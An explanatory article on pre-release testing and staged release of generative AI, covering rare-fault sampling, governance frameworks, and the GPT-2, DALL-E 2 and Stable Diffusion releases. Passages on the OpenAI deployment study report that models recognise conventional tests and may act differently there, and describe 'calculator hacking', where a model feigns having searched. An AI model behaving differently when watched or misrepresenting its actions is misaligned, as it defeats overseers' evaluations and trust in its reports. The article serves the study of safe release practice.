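# Pre-release testing and staged public access for generative AI

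## What pre-release testing and staged release are for

Pre-release testing means checking a generative AI model for dangerous abilities and faults before the public can use it. The developer or outsiders can do the testing. Staged release means opening a model, or successively stronger versions of it, to wider groups over time. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes over nine months. A staged release usually ends in general availability, when anyone who accepts the terms can use the model. Before that, there may be a limited preview, open only to selected or waitlisted users. Organisations that a developer picks to use a model early are called its trusted partners.

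### Why nobody can list a model's faults in advance

A generative model produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the output resembles the training data. Because developers don't program the model's abilities one by one, they have to test it to find out what it can do.

Pre-release testing settles less than one might expect, because the range of possible requests is practically unlimited and the same request can produce different answers on different occasions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that requests a model nearly always refuses can still draw out useful instructions for causing harm if someone repeats them often enough. Testers therefore often need to estimate how frequently a model will do something, and the rate may be tiny. They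 may also miss a dangerous ability because their prompts were poor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, results depend so heavily on the examples and prompts chosen that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do something dangerous.

Users add to the difficulty by doing things the developer didn't anticipate. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list many things that can go wrong with general-purpose models and say the list is incomplete. Their reason, which applies to any such list, is that people overlook things, so no step in safety engineering can provide certainty.

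Testers can run a model through a fixed set of questions, or they can red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find its faults. Red-teamers can adapt their approach to the model. They might look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the model's safeguards (its trained refusals, filters and monitoring). But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the make-up of the team, its instructions and the model's access to tools affect the outcome, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

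### Which releases a developer can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of releases into six levels of access. As access widens, outsiders can study the model better, but the developer has less control over it.

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | There is nothing to withdraw |
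| Gradual or staged | Access that widens in steps | Depends on what each step hands over |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own software, through a programming interface | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, to run on their own machines | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | No |

At most of these levels, the developer also chooses between public access and gated access, which is limited to people it has approved. Gating works reasonably well on a hosted service, where the developer can cancel an account. Solaiman judged it unreliable for downloads, because an approved user can pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion with hosted access only, and the weights leaked 12 days later. By contrast, Meta took down the public demo of its language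 model Galactica within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, has no equivalent way to withdraw it.

This difference underlies what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer offers a model's capabilities only through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Similarly, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the weights of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and proposed staged or gated access instead.

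Staged release fits a little awkwardly in Solaiman's list because it is a movement between states, while the other levels are states. GPT-2's stages differed in model size, but in a limited preview the model can stay the same while the number of users grows. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described stages of increasing openness, from research papers to a hosted interface to the weights. The type of staging matters because a developer that has let too many users onto a hosted service can remove some of them, but it can't take back published weights.

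Even on a hosted service, withdrawal only stops further use. The images, code and instructions that people have already obtained stay in circulation.

### Three purposes

A restricted stage can help a developer find faults, limit the harm those faults do in the meantime, and give software maintainers, banks, schools, legislators and others time to prepare. This head start is the time between restricted access to a capability and its wide availability from any developer. People can use it for societal adaptation, which means changes outside the model, such as patches, laws, detection tools and teaching, that reduce the harm from the model's use.

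Discussions of staged release often conflate these purposes, but a stage can easily serve one and fail another. For example, a preview limited to fifty banks would probably do little harm, since the users have contracts and reputations to protect. But it would also reveal little about how the model treats distressed teenagers, because bank staff won't ask the questions a distressed teenager would. If the preview were secret, no one outside the banks would know to prepare.

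A free public trial, by contrast, reveals faults quickly but exposes everyone to them in the meantime. If a developer announces a dangerous new ability and withholds the model for six months, the delay limits harm from that model. It helps defenders only if they learn enough to know what to fix, and only until a competitor releases something equivalent. If a comparable open-weight model appears after a month, defenders get a head start of one month instead of six.

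The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists staged release mainly under the second purpose, as a way to keep more countermeasures available if misuse or unexpected harm occurs. It covers society's preparations separately and finds little concrete evidence so far that they work.

### How many conversations it takes to find a rare fault

Finding faults conflicts with limiting harm partly because rare faults usually show up only across many conversations. Suppose a fault appears at random in one conversation out of 100,000. If $p$ is that rate and $n$ is the number of test conversations, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. That chance is about 1% with 1,000 test conversations and 95% with 300,000, where the expected number of occurrences is three. A billion conversations after release would contain about 10,000 occurrences.

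The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how common a problem could still be when testing finds no cases. Drug regulators use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. If a side effect appears in none of $n$ patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$. The rule comes from setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$. The table applies both calculations to conversations.

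| Test conversations | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 fault | Highest rate compatible with a clean test | Occurrences in a billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 333 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 in 33,333 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |

Real tests are worryingly small. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in use.

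Suppose a preview carries 10,000 conversations a day, and the developer needs a week to fix a fault after someone notices it. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations takes ten days on average to appear, and fewer than one further occurrence is expected during the repair. A two-week preview would miss it about a quarter of the time. At 100 million conversations a day, the same fault appears within a minute or two of launch, and about 7,000 people encounter it before the fix arrives. Restricting access therefore reduces the number of people harmed per fault found, but slows discovery.

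This sampling doesn't help much with catastrophic faults, where even one occurrence is too many. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a test of one million. Testers have to look for such failures deliberately.

### Where the calculation breaks

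The figures above depend on three assumptions that are doubtful in practice: that somebody recognises the fault when it appears, that the testers resemble the public, and that the harm is immediate.

A test catches a fault only if reviewers recognise it. If they notice one occurrence in ten, a test of 300,000 conversations has a 26% chance of catching the 1-in-100,000 fault, and getting back to 95% takes three million. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who ran the deployment study, addressed this problem explicitly. After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 sampled items of live traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed they would reliably notice a new kind once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds at once. Under those assumptions, the rarest fault they could count on detecting was one in 35,000, or 0.00286%. A 1-in-100,000 fault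 would almost certainly occur in such a sample, but would have only about a 17% chance of occurring at least ten times.

Some faults are invisible in any single conversation. When a model flatters its users slightly too much, each reply looks fine, and reviewing more conversations does not help if reviewers pass every one.

The second assumption, that testers resemble the public, fails in several ways. Professional testers ask harder and stranger questions than ordinary users do. The public includes people in moods and situations that no test panel reproduces. Attackers also learn from each other. Once someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, others can trigger the fault deliberately, so its rate can rise suddenly. Red-teaming deliberately uses testers who don't resemble the public, because a skilled attacker may find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users would hit once in a million conversations.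 However, red-teaming results can't be used to estimate how often the fault will occur in normal use.

Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it does. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably with sample size, so they could use 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method still requires the test requests to come from the same population as the later ones. A trial with real users only partly meets this requirement, because use changes over time.

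Williams and colleagues made their tests more like real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. In the categories of misbehaviour they could compare, where the rate later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It also removed most of the cues that reveal a test, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A model asked to tell tests from real traffic labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

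Across all categories, the method did no better on average at predicting rates for GPT-5.4 than assuming the rates would not change. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The difference arose mostly because the simulated setting did not quite match the live one.

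Some harms take months to show, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill that students no longer practise. A two-week preview will miss them whether it has a hundred users or ten million. Solaiman noted that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, and that after release it can be hard to trace an effect back to a particular system.

### Collingridge's dilemma

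The worry about acting too early or too late is older than generative AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). His example was the car, which was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol or smog. By the time these problems were obvious, cars were everywhere.

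Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this dilemma, and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. By that standard, offering a hosted preview is a good decision and publishing a model's weights is a bad one. But hosted services also become harder to withdraw over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which restates the dilemma as limited knowledge early and limited control late, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival gather around it. A developer can switch off a hosted model on any given day, but is much less likely to do so once thousands of companies have built products on it.

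The most serious objection, from Croy, is that staying correctable costs money and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of air pollution, so the advice to stay correctable requires some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible course may also be the reasonable one. For AI, the objection seems only half right. A developer needs some idea of a fault to decide what to monitor, but it can keep the ability to shut down a server without foreseeing one.

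Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but use only part of his argument. Besides correctability, Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, make systems less sensitive to error, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. A preview run by one company does little for any of these other aims.

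### Van de Poel's conditions for an experiment on society

If some effects of a technology appear only in use, then every introduction of a new technology is an experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) starts from this idea and asks when such an experiment is acceptable. He answers with sixteen conditions, grouped under four principles and adapted from the ethics of medical trials.

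| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor, while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Reasonable prospect of social benefit; clear division of responsibilities |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects are informed; democratically legitimate bodies approve; subjects can influence the experiment; subjects can withdraw |
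| Justice | Protect, exclude or particularly benefit the vulnerable; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

Medical trials rely on each participant's informed consent. Van de Poel argued that this does not transfer to technology. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much others would benefit. People may also be unable to give informed consent because the risks are not yet known. The framework therefore replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a few people.

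Staged release does well on the first row of that table, since it more or less consists of testing before release, monitoring, the ability to stop and gradual scaling. It does badly on the third. People who join a preview accept the terms and can leave, but those whose faces appear in forged images, or who receive scam messages written by a model, never agreed to anything and cannot withdraw. Van de Poel meant the conditions as a framework for argument and allowed weightier reasons to override any of them, so a release that fails one is not automatically wrong. But a developer that adds testers, weeks and monitoring is still the one deciding whether to release, and approval by a democratically legitimate body has to come from outside the company.

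## The release of GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue an opening line or two in the same style for a page or more. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* reprints the best-known sample, which began with a prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation introduced Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who was exploring the mountains with companions. Passages this good usually took several tries. OpenAI put the success rate at about half for subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit, and the failures included descriptions of fires burning under water.

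OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model for researchers to experiment with. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, all of which AI researchers usually shared at the time. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

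### Four releases in nine months

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release of GPT-2 again in six months. In May, it adopted a staged release and published a second, larger version of the model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Large sets of sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of detection |
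| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A trained detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI at first miscounted the parameters of the two smallest models as 117 million and 345 million, so both these and the corrected figures appear in writing from the period.

OpenAI staged the release to learn from each model before releasing the next. People would have time to study and discuss each version, and OpenAI would watch how they used it. Shevlane describes this as a feedback loop between the lab and the outside world. In May OpenAI said that before releasing the 355-million-parameter version it had considered factors including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help that took, how soon others would build an equivalent, what uses had turned up so far, and how much demand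 there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI attached no threshold to any of these, so an outsider could not have worked out in advance what finding would stop the next release. It came closest to naming one in August, when it said it planned to publish the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that.

OpenAI released all four versions of GPT-2 as downloads, so if problems emerged with one model, the company could only delay the next and could do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

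### What the four research partners did

OpenAI also gave the larger models to selected outsiders before releasing them to the public. By August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon designed probes for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin investigated whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after the model was retrained on specialised material. OpenAI shared the models under a non-commercial legal agreement, and the Cornell group also worked under a non-disclosure agreement.

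Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the first one or two sentences of a New York Times article about North Korea's protest over a seized cargo ship and had the model write the rest. They recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and asked each to read one version and rate its credibility. About 500 people took part for each of the three larger model sizes in the summer of 2019.

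The researchers first discarded the weakest outputs, to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. About 66% of readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible, and about 75% found those from the two larger models credible. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, the figure was 72% for the generated stories and 83% for the real article. With 125 readers per story, as in the first round of the survey, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

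Kreps and her co-authors write in their methodological *Appendix* (2020) that they filtered out stories with obvious mistakes, such as a mention of a congressional "Foreign Trade Committee" that does not exist. Yet that committee appears in one of the stories they list as shown to readers. The filter was evidently looser than they describe, which if anything makes the ratings more striking.

A later study used automatically generated stories, without anyone selecting the best. OpenAI reported credibility scores, out of ten, of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

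OpenAI considered these results in its later release decisions. In August it said the credibility findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but released the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement. In November it said the small increase in credibility score, from 6.72 to 6.91, made it more inclined to release the full model. This second argument is reasonable up to a point, since a new model adds little risk if a nearly equivalent one is already public. But the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, had already happened, and if a developer compares each new model only with its last release, small increases can add up to a large one.

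The surveys also measured something narrower than the danger OpenAI had described. Readers in the first experiment said whether a story was credible, not whether a machine had written it. They all read about the same distant event, and few could have checked the facts. More than half had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans. Even when people believe a story, it may not change their minds, and *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that the texts did little to change people's views on policy. (Brundage worked for OpenAI.) Kreps and McCain did not find that very reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they pointed out that the Russian propagandists of 2016 had been trying to entrench opinions, not change them, and that someone with a text generator could also produce so much noise that citizens stop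 listening. Their survey did not test for either effect.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each, which showed that this misuse was technically possible for someone who had the weights. The researchers did not establish whether extremist groups, which already wrote their own propaganda, would find the models worth the effort, or whether the synthetic propaganda would persuade anyone.

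OpenAI ran its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias and published the findings in a model card, a short document describing a model's limits. It said the tests were not comprehensive and that the field lacked standards for such testing.

### Detecting GPT-2's text

OpenAI tested detectors alongside the models because most of its fears would have mattered less if platforms could reliably identify machine-written text. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, compared with 50% for guessing.

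OpenAI built a stronger detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. It was about 95% accurate. Larger models' text was harder to classify, but training on that text made detectors more accurate and robust. This is an argument for releasing large models, or at least their output, to people who build detectors, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for the final release.

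Even 95% accuracy is much less useful than it sounds, because most text is written by people, and a small error rate on human text produces many false accusations. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a platform carries a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate on both kinds would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

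| Accuracy | Machine posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95%, people would have written five out of six flagged posts. An adversary could also make detection less accurate by retraining the model, changing how it picks words, or practising against the detector, which OpenAI had published. OpenAI concluded that detectors had to be combined with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text. The Middlebury group was slightly more hopeful, finding that even a detector with low accuracy on individual texts could give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was using a generator.

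### Looking for misuse

Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people were misusing the smaller models. It found discussion of misuse, mainly for spam and phishing, but no direct misuse. By November, OpenAI had seen no malicious code or instructions either, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Shevlane writes that monitoring for real misuse mattered most, and that OpenAI relied on it more than on outside researchers. Monitoring was also the weakest part of the process. A spammer looking for tips may well post on a forum, but a government agency running a disinformation campaign has no reason to, and such an agency had the money and motive to use GPT-2 at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It also suggested that it had seen little misuse because GPT-2's text was still too unreliable to be much use to criminals. If so, the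 monitoring was accurate, but it was little help in predicting what would happen once models improved.

### The dispute over withholding the model

Academic researchers in the field reacted badly to the February announcement. Howard (2019) summarised their case the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. The researchers said GPT-2 was nothing special, since it was mostly a bigger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and they saw no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype.

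Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point, because demonstrating that something can be done is often the hard part, and every layperson he had shown the results to was amazed. He was torn on whether OpenAI should have released the model. Security researchers who find a flaw normally give people time to prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that custom. But he guessed that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, including trial and error, which a foreign government could easily pay. The delay would therefore mostly affect small organisations, including the people best placed to build defences, and the public would find it hard to understand a tool it couldn't try, both of which sounded to him "like bad outcomes".

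Many researchers also felt shut out. They thought they could help establish GPT-2's risks by studying it, but Shevlane finds that when their access conflicted with preventing the model's spread, OpenAI chose to prevent the spread. He traces part of the dispute to researchers' older tendency to regard the effects of their work on society as something that happened later and elsewhere, beyond their control. OpenAI was proposing that a lab should try to steer those effects through what it published and when.

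The charge of hype is hard to settle because it concerns OpenAI's motives. Withholding the model brought coverage, but OpenAI had also said it wanted to start a public discussion, so the coverage is consistent with either motive. The complaint about access has more substance. OpenAI partly answered it in May by publishing about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, including the sizes it was still withholding. Anyone could use these samples to study the output or train a detector, but they couldn't give the withheld models new prompts or retrain them, as a determined propagandist would.

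### How students rebuilt GPT-2

OpenAI admitted from the start that others could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion, but this depended on the restraint of people it did not control.

Connor Leahy, a student, trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter model in mid-2019 and initially meant to release it. He used a machine more powerful than OpenAI's for about a week. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and further tests in his *Addendum* (2019) showed that the model was far weaker than he had thought. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, its perplexity was 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, but he kept it private, partly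 because someone might use it to build a better one more quickly.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, chose to publish their own full-size model in late August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they modified the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had done, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google supplied the computing, worth about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language modelling before. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried.

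They gave two reasons for publishing. If two newcomers could replicate the model, many others could too, so keeping their copy secret would protect nobody. They also cited the Grover team's finding that large language models were the best tools for countering machine-written text. The replication's substitute for OpenAI's withheld dataset was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

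Other developers had been more cooperative. The Grover team and the software company Hugging Face adopted staged releases of their own, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and in August it reported that none had released a full-size model. "Coordination is difficult, but possible," it concluded. Within days, the Brown students released their full-size model, which largely undercut the other groups' restraint, at least for GPT-2.

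OpenAI came to accept that secrecy no longer worked. By November, others had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete test case of a staged release.

### Whether the delay helped the public adapt

By late August, a little over six months after the announcement, anyone could download a comparable model, so the head start was shorter than the nine months usually cited.

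During the staged release, researchers built Grover and GLTR, a visual detection tool. OpenAI built its own detector, and its partners carried out their studies. OpenAI also gave evidence to Congress in June and began work on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI judged both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

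Kreps and McCain's Brookings article credited the delay with letting OpenAI monitor use and put appropriate safeguards in place. But users could ignore any safeguards that came with the published weights. By November, OpenAI had added a description of the model's biases and a detector that it considered too inaccurate to rely on alone. Newspapers, schools and election officials would have had to cope with any surge of fake text, but there is little sign that they did anything in those months that they would not otherwise have done. They had little reason to, since no surge came.

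That absence makes the case hard to judge. If OpenAI had released everything in February, the outcome might have been the same, because GPT-2 was too clumsy to be worth misusing. Neither the partners' studies nor the monitoring shows whether the delay worked or was unnecessary. The clearest gain was practice. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI, later compared such forecasts to financial trading, where one can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, Willison notes, training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20.

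### Recognising AI text since GPT-2

Models now write far better than GPT-2 did, and some people are much better than others at recognising model-written text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time.

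Articles give readers more to go on than a short chat, and some readers have become very good at judging them. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked annotators to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human-written and machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one, even though some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised. The five had no special training and had apparently picked up the skill by using the models, which lends some support to Howard's worry that a tool people can't try stays mysterious to them.

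Detection software has improved too. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one based on RoBERTa. The commercial products did better, and the best, Pangram, had error rates near zero across several kinds of text, even when tools had been used to disguise machine writing. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much machine-written text. OpenAI's 2019 target of 99.9% would allow only a fifth as many, so a platform checking millions of posts would still need people to review what the software flags.

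## Image generators from DALL-E 2 to Grok

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, turns a written description into a picture and can edit pictures that users upload. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, so it could add users in stages, change the rules and close accounts. It had staged the release of GPT-2 differently, by publishing larger and larger models. In August 2022 the startup Stability AI released a comparable generator, Stable Diffusion, as a download. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began editing photographs of people with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but all three raised concerns about fake pictures of real people, especially sexual ones.

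### DALL-E 2's waiting list

OpenAI began by filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data, a process described in its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), filtering out sexual content also caused the model to produce fewer images of women in general.

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red-team DALL-E 2. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. At first about 400 people had access, including OpenAI employees and board members as well as academics and artists the company had picked. None of them could use the images commercially. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, its earlier text generator, which vetted companies were using commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias.

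| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | OpenAI's figures | Rules on faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | About 400 people, including staff | 200 outside users at the start | No sharing of realistic faces |
| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | 3 million images so far | Same |
| June | Same | None published | Users may share invented faces; no public figures, no uploads of realistic faces |
| July | People on the waiting list, by invitation | 1 million invitations planned | Same |
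| September | Anyone who signs up | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day | Users may upload real faces, with consent |
| November | Also developers, through an API | 3 million users, 4 million images a day | Same |

The dates here come from OpenAI's posts at the time. The timeline in its later post, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), puts the first three stages about a month earlier. The November figures come from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022).

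On 18 May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images people had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. The rate of confirmed violations was therefore at most about 0.015%, or one in 6,700 images. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, that would be up to 450 violations. At September's 2 million images a day, the same rate would mean up to 300 violations a day.

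That rate probably makes the model look safer than it was. OpenAI had chosen the first users, who had reputations to lose, and filters stopped some bad requests before any image appeared. The rate also leaves out violations that nobody flagged. OpenAI gave no updated rate in its July and September announcements, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the early users' behaviour had predicted the public's, which would have been the most useful thing to learn from the staged release.

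### What OpenAI changed during the preview

During the first weeks, OpenAI asked users not to share realistic images that included faces. In June it dropped this rule for faces of people who don't exist, after adding two safeguards. According to Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, the system now rejected attempts to depict any public figure, where earlier it had blocked only politicians, and it refused uploads of human faces.

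In September OpenAI allowed face uploads again. Users had said they missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves, Gizmodo reported, and the company believed its new detection and response techniques would limit misuse. The rules still barred uploading someone's picture without their consent. A user could get around this rule by lying, so the protection depended on the filters against sexual and other prohibited content.

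Early users also flagged biased images. DALL-E 2 tended to show people in certain jobs as one sex or race. In July OpenAI began adjusting requests that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. This result shows that people noticed more variety, but not that the variety matched any real population, which was OpenAI's stated aim.

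Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that nobody could predict many of DALL-E 2's problems, which made it worthwhile "to get in contact with reality". Vox's reporter replied that many of them were already known, and seems to be right about the two biggest changes. When the preview began, OpenAI's own risk document already showed the biased pictures of lawyers and flight attendants, and the company had restricted faces from the start. The preview gave OpenAI time and examples for building better safeguards against these known dangers. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) also credits the preview with more accurate content filters, which is plausible, since tuning a filter takes many real requests.

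Brundage mentioned another motive for the timing of the release. Some OpenAI researchers were keen to get the model out because they could see others catching up.

### Stable Diffusion's leak and open release

Within months, Stability AI was running a much larger test than DALL-E 2's preview, measured by number of images. By early August 2022, more than 10,000 people were testing Stable Diffusion and making 1.7 million images a day, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. In two days they made more images than DALL-E 2's users had made in the first several weeks of its preview.

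But the size of a test matters little if the developer has already decided what to do. In the same announcement, the company promised a public release "soon" and said the test images had given it numerous insights, but it named none that might delay the release. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures, a gap that could be identified without testers.

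On 10 August, Stability AI gave the model to researchers, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric. The weights soon leaked to the message board 4chan, where users made nude pictures of celebrities. Mind Matters (2022) reports that Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate". On 22 August, the company released the weights to the public.

The date of the leak is slightly uncertain. Solaiman puts it 12 days after hosted access began, while AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the abuse to 17 August, a week after researchers got the model. Both can be right if hosted access began around 5 August. By ActuIA's dates, 12 days is also exactly the gap between the researcher release and the open release, so the leak and the open release may have been confused.

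The leak brought public access forward by only a few days, since Stability AI already planned to release nearly the same file. That decision had far larger effects than the leak, though people often describe the episode as a careful plan that failed. The leak does show how quickly a restricted download can spread.

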